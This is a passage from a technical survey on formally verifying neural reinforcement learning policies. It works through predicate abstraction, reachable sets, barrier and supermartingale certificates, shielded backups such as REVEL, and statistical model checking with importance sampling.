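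Storm has methods for handling larger models, which Volk and colleagues illustrate with the orchard game. The game has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. A decision diagram, which stores repeated patterns only once, represents the transitions with 946 nodes. Storm can also merge states that have the same future, a technique called bisimulation. For example, the players' chances are the same with three apples and one pear left as with one apple and three pears. Merging reduces the number of states by 95 per cent.

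A neural policy can undo these savings. If it treats apples and pears differently, the two positions no longer have the same future, so Storm cannot merge them. COOL-MC also has to run the network on each state separately, so it cannot benefit from a compressed description of the states.

Policy predicate abstraction avoids listing the states by grouping them according to predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced the method in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*.

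Suppose a robot's state consists of its distance $d$ from a charger and its battery charge $b$, both whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each move uses one unit of charge, and the robot must never run out of charge away from the charger. The predicate $b \ge d$, which means the robot has enough charge to reach the charger, divides the 10,201 states into two groups. A solver searches for a state with $b \ge d$ in which the policy's action leads to $b < d$. If the policy turns back whenever $b - d$ is less than 2, no such state exists. A single search, using one copy of the network, therefore covers all 5,151 states with enough charge and proves the policy safe for runs of any length. This is an inductive proof like those described earlier, with the predicate as the invariant.

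Grouping can also cause false alarms. Suppose the robot always leaves the charger with 100 units. Moving away then lowers $b - d$ by two and moving back leaves it unchanged, so $b - d$ is always even. A policy that turns back only when $b - d$ is less than 1 is therefore still safe. But the solver will find a state with $b - d = 1$, where the policy sends the robot too far away to get home. Nothing in the solver's input excludes this state, although the robot never reaches it.

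In the 2022 version, people had to supply suitable predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step. When the program finds a path from a starting group to an unsafe one, it tries to turn the path into a real run. If this fails because the policy would choose a different action at some point, the program adds predicates that separate the state it has reached from a state where the policy does choose the required action, and searches again. The paper proves that this procedure always ends with either a proof of safety or a real failing run, though it may take a very long time.

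The tests covered 27 policies for planning problems such as stacking blocks and solving sliding-tile puzzles, with a time limit of 12 hours. The best version proved 14 policies safe, found failing runs for six, and ran out of time on seven. The proofs took between nine seconds and nearly 12 hours. nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker given the networks as part of its input, proved no policies safe, although it found some of the failing runs much faster.

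All these networks had two hidden layers of between 16 and 64 nodes. For one task with four blocks, increasing the layers from 32 to 64 nodes raised the time from ten minutes to seven hours. The policy for the three bridges had four layers of 512 nodes and took less than a minute to check. An engineer choosing between the two methods should therefore consider whether the network or the state space is larger. Neither method is likely to work if both are large.

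The early versions allowed for every possible outcome but ignored probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) added them. This makes refutation harder, because one failing run does not violate a specification that permits some failures. The program must collect failing runs until their combined probability exceeds the limit, then confirm that they can all begin in the same starting state. The program produced useful upper and lower bounds on the failure probability, whereas established probabilistic model checkers could "barely solve anything" when given the network as part of the model.

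### Obtaining the model

All these methods require a formal model of the environment, but many agents train in simulators written as ordinary programs. Somebody has to restate the simulator's rules in a language such as PRISM, specifying when each action is available and how likely each outcome is. Pranger and Könighofer point out that many reinforcement learning practitioners don't know such languages. They therefore built a set of grid environments that generate their own PRISM models, so the model and the simulator match by construction. They plan to do the same for robot simulators.

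For other environments, a shield's designer usually models only what matters for safety, such as the positions of the robot and the people around it. The designer must also write a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. If the model omits something relevant or the function contains a mistake, the shield may permit a dangerous action, and the model checker will not detect the error.

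Real systems pose a further difficulty because their probabilities must be measured or assumed. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) verifies policies that run on quantum computers, where hardware errors can change the chosen action. The model is exact if the policy was trained in a simulator with known noise, but Gross describes it as an idealised approximation for a policy trained on a real device, because nobody knows the true noise exactly.

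The bridge model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the policy receives each bridge's true condition. Gross cites studies in which inspectors' ratings of the same component differed by several points. Replacing the exact rating of one bridge with one of three broad categories hardly changed the failure probability. This is mildly reassuring, but the test did not include incorrect ratings.

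### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

Suppose the real floor is more slippery than the engineer assumed, and a robot going fast slips with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. The crash probability is then 0.04/0.84, or 4.8 per cent. The real robot exceeds the 3 per cent limit, even though the engineer's proof that the policy stays within it is correct for the assumed slip probability.

One remedy is to leave the uncertain number as a variable. If $p$ is the probability of a slip, the crash probability of the fast robot is

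$$x_{\text{start}}(p) = \frac{0.2\,p}{1 - 0.8\,p}$$

This stays below 3 per cent as long as $p$ is less than about 0.134, so the engineer can measure the floor with an error of up to 0.02 if the estimate is 0.10, but an error of up to 0.05 is too large. Storm can derive such formulas automatically, but they quickly become unmanageable. Volk and colleagues report that the formula for a reduced version of the orchard game, with only 90 states, is already very large. Storm can also check, without writing out the formula, whether a property holds for all values in a given range.

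Interval MDPs, another remedy, replace each uncertain probability with a range, like the one suggested earlier for the blind corner. The checker then calculates the result for the least favourable values in those ranges. If $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.15, the fast robot's crash probability is between 1.0 and 3.4 per cent, so the engineer cannot certify that the robot meets the 3 per cent limit. Robust MDPs also allow other sets of probabilities, such as all distributions within a certain distance of the measured frequencies.

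Intervals are also useful when the environment is known but has too many states to check individually. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups similar states and calculates the lowest and highest probability of the policy choosing each action in any state in the group. The groups and probability ranges form an interval MDP that covers everything the policy might do over a fixed number of steps. If the ranges are too wide, the method splits the groups.

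Small uncertainties in transition probabilities can have large effects over a long run. Volk and colleagues allowed the probability of each face of the die in the orchard game to vary by 1/36 around 1/6. With the least favourable values, the players' best chance of winning fell from 63 to 43 per cent, and with the most favourable it rose to 80 per cent. This uncertainty affects the result more than how well the players choose. Measuring the transition probabilities more accurately may therefore do more to secure a guarantee for a trained policy in such an environment than training it further.

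## Proofs for continuous systems: reachable sets and certificates

A model checker needs a finite number of states, but a robot's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states. An engineer can divide the state space into small cells, but the number of cells grows quickly with the dimension. For a quadrotor described by 12 numbers, dividing the range of each number into 100 intervals gives 10²⁴ cells. Proofs about such systems therefore deal with regions of states at once.

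### Following a set of states through the loop

One method starts with the set of all possible initial states and calculates, step by step, where the policy and the environment can take it:

$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{t+1} = f(\mathcal{R}_t; \pi)$$

Here $f$ is one step of the closed loop, in which the policy $\pi$ chooses an action for each state in $\mathcal{R}_t$ and the environment responds. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses these sets to prove that a system reaches its goal without entering a forbidden region. The proof requires that the last set lie entirely inside the goal and that no set overlap the forbidden region. It establishes a safety property for a fixed number of steps and a liveness property with a deadline.

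The exact sets are too hard to compute for a neural policy, so tools calculate larger sets that contain them, as some solvers do for the outputs of a single network. These sets are larger still if the tool doesn't keep track of which action belongs to which state. Suppose the next state is $x' = x + u$, the policy's action $u$ is always within 0.05 of $-0.5x$, and $x$ starts between −1 and 1. A tool that bounds the actions separately calculates that $u$ lies between −0.55 and 0.55. It then has to allow every such action in every state, so its next set runs from −1.55 to 1.55. This range allows for a robot at $x = 1$ moving further out, which never happens under the policy.

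Everett and colleagues avoid this by enclosing the network between two linear functions of its input, here $-0.5x - 0.05$ and $-0.5x + 0.05$. Substituting these into the dynamics shows that $x'$ is within 0.05 of $0.5x$, so it lies between −0.55 and 0.55. If the same bounds hold everywhere, ten steps of the cruder method give a range of about ±63, while the linear functions give about ±0.1. In their experiments, the bounds were five times less conservative than those of the best earlier method and took 150 times less computing time. They also analysed a system with 270 state variables, and worked out how to run the analysis backwards to find starting states guaranteed to lead to a given target.

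Their basic method assumes linear dynamics, with extensions for some nonlinear ones. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, had already dealt with vehicles whose motion follows nonlinear differential equations. They turned the network itself into such a system. Their networks use sigmoid nodes, which squash any number $z$ into the range from 0 to 1. If a quantity $s$ starts at 0.5 and follows

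$$\frac{ds}{dt} = z\,s\,(1-s)$$

for one unit of time, it ends exactly at the sigmoid of $z$. A program that tracks moving vehicles can therefore also track a signal through the network, layer by layer.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to prove that a network trained by reinforcement learning would drive an underpowered car up a hill, a standard task called Mountain Car. They also proved that another network would fly a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers. A method based on an optimisation solver was faster for small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers.

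### Why the bounds loosen

Reachable sets can grow even when the real system does not. Suppose a square set of states, one metre wide, turns by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. The smallest such box that contains the turned square is cos 45° + sin 45° = √2, or about 1.41 metres, wide. At the next step the tool turns this whole box, including corners that the system cannot reach, and again needs a box 1.41 times as wide. After $t$ steps the width is

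$$w_t = (\sqrt{2})^t$$

The box is 32 metres wide after ten steps, although the true set is still a square one metre wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 metres wide. If there is an obstacle five metres away, the proof fails even though the system never comes near it.

This example has no network or noise, so the whole error comes from the shape of the stored sets. A better choice is a zonotope, which consists of all points $c + G\beta$, where $c$ is the centre, $G$ is a matrix and each entry of $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating $c$ and the columns of $G$. But the network's nonlinear layers and most real dynamics do not map zonotopes to zonotopes, so the tool still has to enclose their results in a zonotope, and the excess can build up over a long run.

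Splitting the initial set can also make the overall bound much tighter. If the tool cuts the square into 100 smaller ones, each grows from 0.1 to 3.2 metres wide in ten steps. In 12 dimensions, cutting each side into ten in the same way would produce 10¹² pieces.

### Twelve shared benchmarks

These limits are visible in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition that has included closed loops with neural controllers since 2019. Its shared benchmarks are a partial exception to the statement by Marzari and colleagues that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools attempted up to 12 of these benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove some of the requirements.

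| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | not reported | no proof |

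In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach its goal in six seconds. Reinforcement learning produced two controllers of the same size and structure. The standard controller learned from single states, while the robust one learned from sets of states. CORA proved the robust controller correct about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the robust one. A developer who expects to need a proof can therefore make the proof much easier by changing how the controller is trained.

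Reinforcement learning also produced the docking controller, which no tool has verified for the full set of initial states. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a nonlinear requirement, since the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. The spacecraft can also start very close to that limit. At the nearest starting point, about 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the initial speed can be as high as 0.396, so even a slight over-estimate of the speed crosses the limit. JuliaReach found a proof after its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

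Shrinking the initial set also helped with a pole balanced on a cart. CORA proved that the controller stabilises the pole, but only after its developers cut the initial range of each of the four variables to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 decisions, each of which can loosen the bounds on the reachable set.

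Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, includes the feedback between advisories that the single-decision tests of ACAS Xu omit. Each second, one of nine networks advises the pilot how to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds.

If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the requirement holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, the requirement also fails at 22.5. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so these failures are not collisions. None of the proofs covers a pilot who switches between the permitted accelerations.

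Small differences in the model can reverse a result. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, found a violation, because it assumes that the network reacts continuously. (For another benchmark, attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in a table but describe it as a proof in the text.)

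Marzari and colleagues' statement is thus too strong for neural controllers in general, but closer to the truth for reinforcement learning. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the 12 benchmarks. Many of the other controllers learned to imitate an existing controller. None of the benchmarks assigns probabilities to random events. There is no common file format for a complete closed-loop problem, and participants receive the specifications as plain text.

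Multi-step verification may have lagged because researchers inherited the wrong tools or because it is difficult. The competition also suggests that difficulty is a large part of the explanation. After eight years of shared benchmarks, the networks still have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, whereas solvers for single decisions can handle some classifiers with over 100 million parameters. These sizes do not directly measure what the tools can do, because the organisers choose the benchmarks. But the organisers kept the same 12 problems in 2026 partly because several remain open, and the set of solved instances hardly changed from the year before.

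### Certificates that cover every horizon

Reachable sets normally cover a fixed number of steps. A barrier certificate can prove safety for runs of any length without following them. It is a function $B$ that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x\\
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every initial state } x\\
B(x') &\le B(x) && \text{for every possible transition from } x \text{ to } x'
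\end{aligned}
$$

A run starts with $B$ at or below zero, and $B$ never rises, so the run cannot reach an unsafe state.

Suppose $x$ is a robot's distance in metres from the centre of a corridor, with positive numbers to the right, and the walls are just beyond one metre on either side. At each step, the policy steers back by a tenth of the distance, and bumps in the floor push the robot by up to 0.1 metres:

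$$x' = 0.9x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1$$

If $|x| \le 1$, then $|x'| \le 0.9 + 0.1 = 1$, so a robot that starts between the walls stays between them forever.

The corresponding certificate is $B(x) = \max(0, |x| - 1)$, which is zero between the walls and positive beyond them. As the robot moves, this value stays at zero if the robot starts between the walls and falls while the robot is beyond them, because there $0.9|x| + 0.1$ is less than $|x|$. For a robot that starts at the centre, the reachable set after $t$ steps is $|x| \le 1 - 0.9^t$, which gives bounds of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 for the first three steps. These sets keep growing without ever reaching the walls, so a tool that only lists them can never finish the proof.

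The simpler function $|x| - 1$ violates the third condition, since a bump can move the robot from 0 to 0.1 and so raise the function from −1 to −0.9. This rise is harmless, and many definitions allow it by requiring only that $B$ never pass from non-positive to positive. For systems that move continuously, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, check only the boundary where $B(x) = 0$. There they require

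$$\sum_i \frac{\partial B}{\partial x_i}\, f_i(x) < 0$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the speed at which the $i$-th state variable changes. The sum is the rate at which $B$ changes along the motion, so the condition means that every run at the boundary is heading back towards the safe side.

Every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate, such as the function $B$ that is 0 on all reachable states and 1 on all others. But writing down this function requires the exact reachable set, so a certificate can be hard to find even though one exists.

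Lyapunov functions serve a similar purpose for liveness. A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and keeps decreasing as the system runs. It guarantees that the system will be near the target by a given time only if it decreases fast enough, for example by a fixed fraction at each step. Without bumps, $|x|$ is such a function for the corridor robot because it shrinks by 10 per cent per step, so a robot that starts one metre from the centre is within a centimetre of it after 44 steps. No such proof is possible with bumps, because they can keep the robot away from the centre indefinitely.

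### Certificates for random dynamics

Suppose a robot stands on a platform, $d$ metres from the edge. At each step, wind blows it one metre towards the edge with probability 0.1, and otherwise it moves one metre away. No barrier certificate can exist, because several gusts in a row would push the robot off. But falls are unlikely, and a supermartingale can prove this. It is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 on every unsafe state, and does not rise *on average* from any safe state:

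$$\mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \le V(x)$$

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start:

$$\Pr(\exists t: x_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}}) \le V(x_0)$$

This is because the average value of $V$ is still at most $V(x_0)$ if each run is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe. The value of $V$ is at least 1 for the runs that have become unsafe and at least 0 for the others, so the fraction of unsafe runs is at most $V(x_0)$.

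For the robot on the platform, $V(d) = 9^{-d}$ works, with $V = 1$ once the robot has fallen. When $d$ is at least 1, the average value after one step is

$$0.1 \times 9^{-(d-1)} + 0.9 \times 9^{-(d+1)} = 9^{-d}$$

so $V$ stays level on average. (Closer to the edge, it falls on average.) A robot that starts three metres from the edge therefore has at most a 1 in 729 chance of ever falling, or about 0.14 per cent, however long it operates.

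Model checkers solve similar equations for finite systems. The exact failure probability satisfies the supermartingale condition with equality. Relaxing this to an inequality gives up exactness, but any function that meets the conditions provides a valid bound. The bound can still be useless, as with the constant function $V = 1$, which always meets the conditions but proves only that the risk is at most 100 per cent.

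### Training a network to be a certificate

For complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. They train it on sampled states until it meets the conditions at those states. A solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, they add this counterexample to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. FOSSIL is a well-known tool that works this way. Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates still leave a neural network to verify, namely the certificate itself.

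A counterexample to the certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, since a better certificate may exist, but it is useful to know for certain that a candidate is wrong. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for certificates built from ReLU nodes, so its algorithm can refute an invalid candidate as well as prove a valid one. Researchers also train supermartingales. The works cited in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) include a learner-verifier framework for neural controllers of stochastic systems and a method that uses logarithmic certificates. Logarithms are convenient when probabilities are tiny. In the platform example, $V$ is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ at ten metres, but its logarithm is a straight line.

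Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and verification. At each training step they push entire regions through the network, as zonotopes, and calculate how far the worst possible value is from meeting each condition. When this loss reaches zero, the conditions hold for every state in those regions, so no separate solver is needed. They tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine dimensions, training ten times on each. Some of the results were:

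| System | Dimensions | Kranzlmüller and colleagues | FOSSIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s, 100% success | 0.1 s, 100% success |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 s, 100% | 5.7 s, 90% |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 s, 100% | 12.2 s, 70% |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.6 s, 100% |

The new method always succeeded and was faster than FOSSIL on nine of the 13 systems. It took longest on a system with only two dimensions, so the shape of the dynamics can affect running time more than the number of dimensions does. However, the perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. On a four-dimensional linear system, the simplest network succeeded every time, while the deepest succeeded in only 30 to 50 per cent of runs. On the exponential system, the simplest network never succeeded.

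None of the 13 systems contains a reinforcement learning policy. The method could in principle treat a policy and its environment as one system, but it would then also have to enclose the policy network's outputs, which would probably loosen the bounds.

### Replacing the network with something provable

If a policy network is too complicated to verify, an engineer can replace it with a simpler policy. In 2018, Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. VIPER collects training examples as DAgger does, with the network as the expert, but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

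Each path through the tree leads to one fixed action, and a solver can check the paths separately. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong. They reported that their trees performed as well as the original networks, but the inputs were a few meaningful numbers. A small tree is unlikely to match a network that works directly from camera images.

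He Zhu and colleagues (2019) kept the network and added a program as a backup. They searched for a simple program that approximates the network, together with an invariant that proves the program safe. The network controls the system unless it proposes an action that might take the state outside the invariant, in which case the program takes over.

Both methods produce the simpler policy only after training, so they do not protect an agent while it learns. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, solved this problem with REVEL. At every stage of training, the policy has the form

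$$
h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if every possible next state lies in } \phi\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where $f$ is the network, $g$ is a simple backup policy and $\phi$ is an invariant that proves $g$ safe. REVEL starts with a backup that somebody has written by hand. It trains a network to imitate this backup and improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then fits a new, provably safe backup to the improved policy, and repeats the process.

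In the corridor example, the backup can be the policy that steers back by a tenth of the distance, with $|x| \le 1$ as the invariant. Suppose the robot is at 0.8 metres. If the network's action would move it 0.05 metres further out, the robot cannot pass 0.95 metres even with the worst bump, so it takes that action. If the action would move it 0.15 metres further out, the robot might reach 1.05 metres, so the backup moves it 0.08 metres towards the centre instead. As with the shields calculated by model checkers, nobody has to verify the network.

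| Method | What controls the system | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | a decision tree | the tree |
| Zhu and colleagues | the network, with a program as backup | the program and the rule for switching |
| REVEL | the network, with a piecewise linear backup | the backup and the rule for switching |

A proof about one of these objects does not automatically apply to the network. For example, a proof about a VIPER tree would not apply if a company installed the original network instead.

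Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten continuous control tasks. It performed as well as or better than a standard algorithm, DDPG, on seven of them and slightly worse on two. On four tasks it also beat a version of REVEL whose backup never changed, in two cases by a wide margin. The fixed backup was too cautious, for example slowing a car down long before it came close to the one in front. DDPG violated the safety requirement during training on eight tasks, and so did CPO, an algorithm designed for safe learning.

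The main drawback was computing time. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87 per cent of its time searching for safe backups. On one task this search took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for updating the network. But direct verification was impractical, because existing tools could not verify any of the networks within half an hour.

### Known or bounded dynamics

Nearly all these proofs need a trustworthy description of the environment. Verisig requires the vehicle's differential equations. Everett and colleagues assume the engineer knows the matrices in the equations of motion and the limits of the noise, though not its distribution. For REVEL, Anderson and colleagues wrote a worst-case model of each task by hand, replacing curves such as sines with straight lines above and below them. If the equations are unknown, an engineer could train a second neural network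 to imitate the environment, but Ivanov and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a proof about the imitation would apply to the real system.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) is a partial exception, because its method needs only a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The method works for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In the paper's traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars on any stretch later. If "unsafe" means too many cars, the fullest state in a region is the worst one, so a few simulations from extreme states can cover the whole region.

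This allowed Alavi and colleagues to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds, using 13,666 simulator queries. Two earlier sample-based methods did not finish within 12 hours on a different system with only three variables. Running time again depended on more than dimension, since a biological model with 1,000 variables took the new method nearly four hours.

Few robots are monotone. Moving a robot slightly to the right may cause it to pass an obstacle on the right instead of the left, which can shift all its later positions in either direction. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds may be loose. For the rotating square, the usual embedding tracks the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, which gives the same box that grows by a factor of 1.41 at every step.

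Even a method that needs only bounds on the dynamics fails if the bounds are wrong. If the bumps in the corridor can push the robot by 0.11 metres instead of 0.1, a robot that starts at the centre can hit the wall after 23 steps. Measurements alone cannot rule out the larger bumps, because they may be too rare to have been measured.

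## Estimating failure probability from simulated runs

Engineers who cannot write down a system's dynamics, or even bound them, can still run the policy many times in a simulator and count the failures. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes how statistical model checking turns this count into an estimate with a known margin of error. A program generates random runs, checks each one against the specification, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability that a run satisfies it. The program doesn't store the states it visits, so it can handle models with billions of states in a small, constant amount of memory.

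### How many runs are enough

Let $\mu$ be the true failure probability and $\hat\mu$ the fraction of $n$ independent runs that fail. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) lists several ways to bound the difference between them. The simplest is an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959, often called the Hoeffding bound:

$$\Pr(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

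If the tester accepts a probability $\delta$ of being wrong, solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this is $\ln 40 / 0.0002$, or about 18,445 runs. The number is the same for a corridor with four states as for a game with $10^{170}$ states. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many runs.

Exact model checking gave a crash probability of 2.17 per cent for the robot that always goes fast on a wet floor. In 18,445 simulated runs, a tester would see about 401 crashes. With an error of one percentage point, the true figure could be between 1.2 and 3.2 per cent, so the tester could not confirm that the robot stays below its limit of 3 per cent. The bound is loose because it must hold for every $\mu$, including 0.5, where the count varies most. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is also sound, uses the observed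 count. For 401 crashes it runs from about 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, below the limit.

Comparing many policies requires more runs of each, because one in 20 of the 95 per cent intervals may be wrong. D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted error probability, $\delta$, among the policies. With 100 policies, $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 for each, and the number of runs per policy rises from 18,445 to 41,471.

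An estimate with an error of one percentage point is too coarse to show that failures are rarer than one in a million. If no run fails, the tester can claim this with 95 per cent confidence once $(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05$, which takes about three million runs. If the test plan allows for one failure, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within a tenth of its value would take about 384 million.

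Even less extreme rates take many runs to measure. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the baseline policy for Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 0.036 per cent of runs. Seeing one failure therefore takes about 2,800 runs on average, and seeing 100 takes about 280,000. If a physical robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including any failures.

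### A neural network on a racetrack

Mazouni and colleagues describe deep statistical model checking, which Gros and colleagues (not the Gross of COOL-MC) developed to apply the method to neural policies. At each step, the program passes the current state of a formal MDP to the network, which returns an action, and then samples the next state from the model. Like COOL-MC, the program doesn't need to analyse the network. If the network selects an unavailable action, the run enters a special "stalled" state, so the mistake shows up in the results, whereas COOL-MC would substitute another action.

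Gros and colleagues tested the method on Racetrack, a game on squared paper in which a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall. At each step the policy can change the car's speed by one square in each direction, but with probability 0.2 the road is slippery and the change has no effect. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 nodes. For each square of the track, the program estimated the outcome for a car starting there at rest to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence.

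On the smallest of three tracks, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most squares. On the other two, it was above 0.5 over large areas. Maps of these probabilities also showed faults that were not visible in the training statistics. On one track, the average reward was highest after 90,000 training episodes, slightly higher than after 70,000. But from an area near the start, the later network reached the finish less than a quarter of the time. On a ring-shaped track, one network had always started from the starting line during training. It happened to find the finish by the bottom route first, so it learned nothing about the top part of the ring.

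A finer grid increased the model to almost 150 million states, but the number of runs per square hardly changed. Computing time per square grew in proportion to map size because each run became longer. Middling policies needed the most runs because their outcomes varied most. Covering every square still takes a lot of computing time, and the scaling experiments took 158,377 processing hours in total.

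Mazouni and colleagues point out that the method requires a formal, executable model. A tester who only wants a failure probability can use any simulator instead. With a formal model, however, an exact model checker can also calculate the best achievable result, at least for smaller maps. Gros and colleagues raised the probability of a slip to 0.5, compared the network with this best result, and found that it did about as well as possible near the finish but much worse elsewhere.

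### Making rare failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate. Suppose fog occurs in one run out of 1,000, and a robot crashes in one foggy run out of ten but never in clear weather. Its crash probability is 0.0001, so 1,000 ordinary runs will probably include no crash. If the tester simulates fog in half of the runs, about 50 out of 1,000 will end in a crash. Fog is 500 times more common in these runs than in ordinary ones, so each crash counts as 1/500, and the estimate is $50/(500 \times 1{,}000) = 0.0001$. Ordinary sampling would take about 500,000 runs to produce 50 crashes.

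In general, if $p(x)$ is the real probability of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the tester simulates them, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, c_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. This is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single test. Suppose the robot also crashes in one clear run out of 10,000, which doubles its crash probability to about 0.0002, and the tester simulates fog in 999 runs out of 1,000. The one clear run will almost certainly end safely, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, half the true figure. If that run ends in a crash, its weight of 999 will raise the estimate to nearly 1. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*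 (2025) reports a similar problem in an experiment with three separate failure regions. One method, which seldom drew samples far from the failures it had already found, missed the third region and gave biased estimates.

A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs, say 10 per cent, from the ordinary distribution. Then $q(x)$ is at least $0.1\,p(x)$, so no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a limit to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. But the safeguard does not ensure that every kind of failure appears in the sample. In the fog example, 100 ordinary runs would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a crash in clear weather. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) first search widely for failures, then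 fit a sampling distribution that gives estimates with finite variance. They acknowledge that such estimates can still be unstable for a given number of samples.

Weights are harder to control for a policy than for a classifier. If the tester changes the probabilities at every step of a run, the run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step has a weight of 1.1, a run of 100 steps has a weight of about 13,800.

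### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) avoided this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by changing only the starting conditions. They wanted a neural network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, but good agents failed too rarely for it to learn from. An agent that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing fell only once in about 110,000 runs. It had fallen far more often earlier in training, so they trained the predictor on the existing training records, which included those falls, and gave it the stage of training as an additional input.

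If $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure from starting condition $x$, they sampled with

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

If the predictor is accurate, this choice of $q$ minimises $\sum_x p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, the only part of the variance that depends on $q$. To sample from $q$, they drew starting conditions from the ordinary distribution $p$ and kept each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as $f(x)$ is positive wherever the agent can fail.

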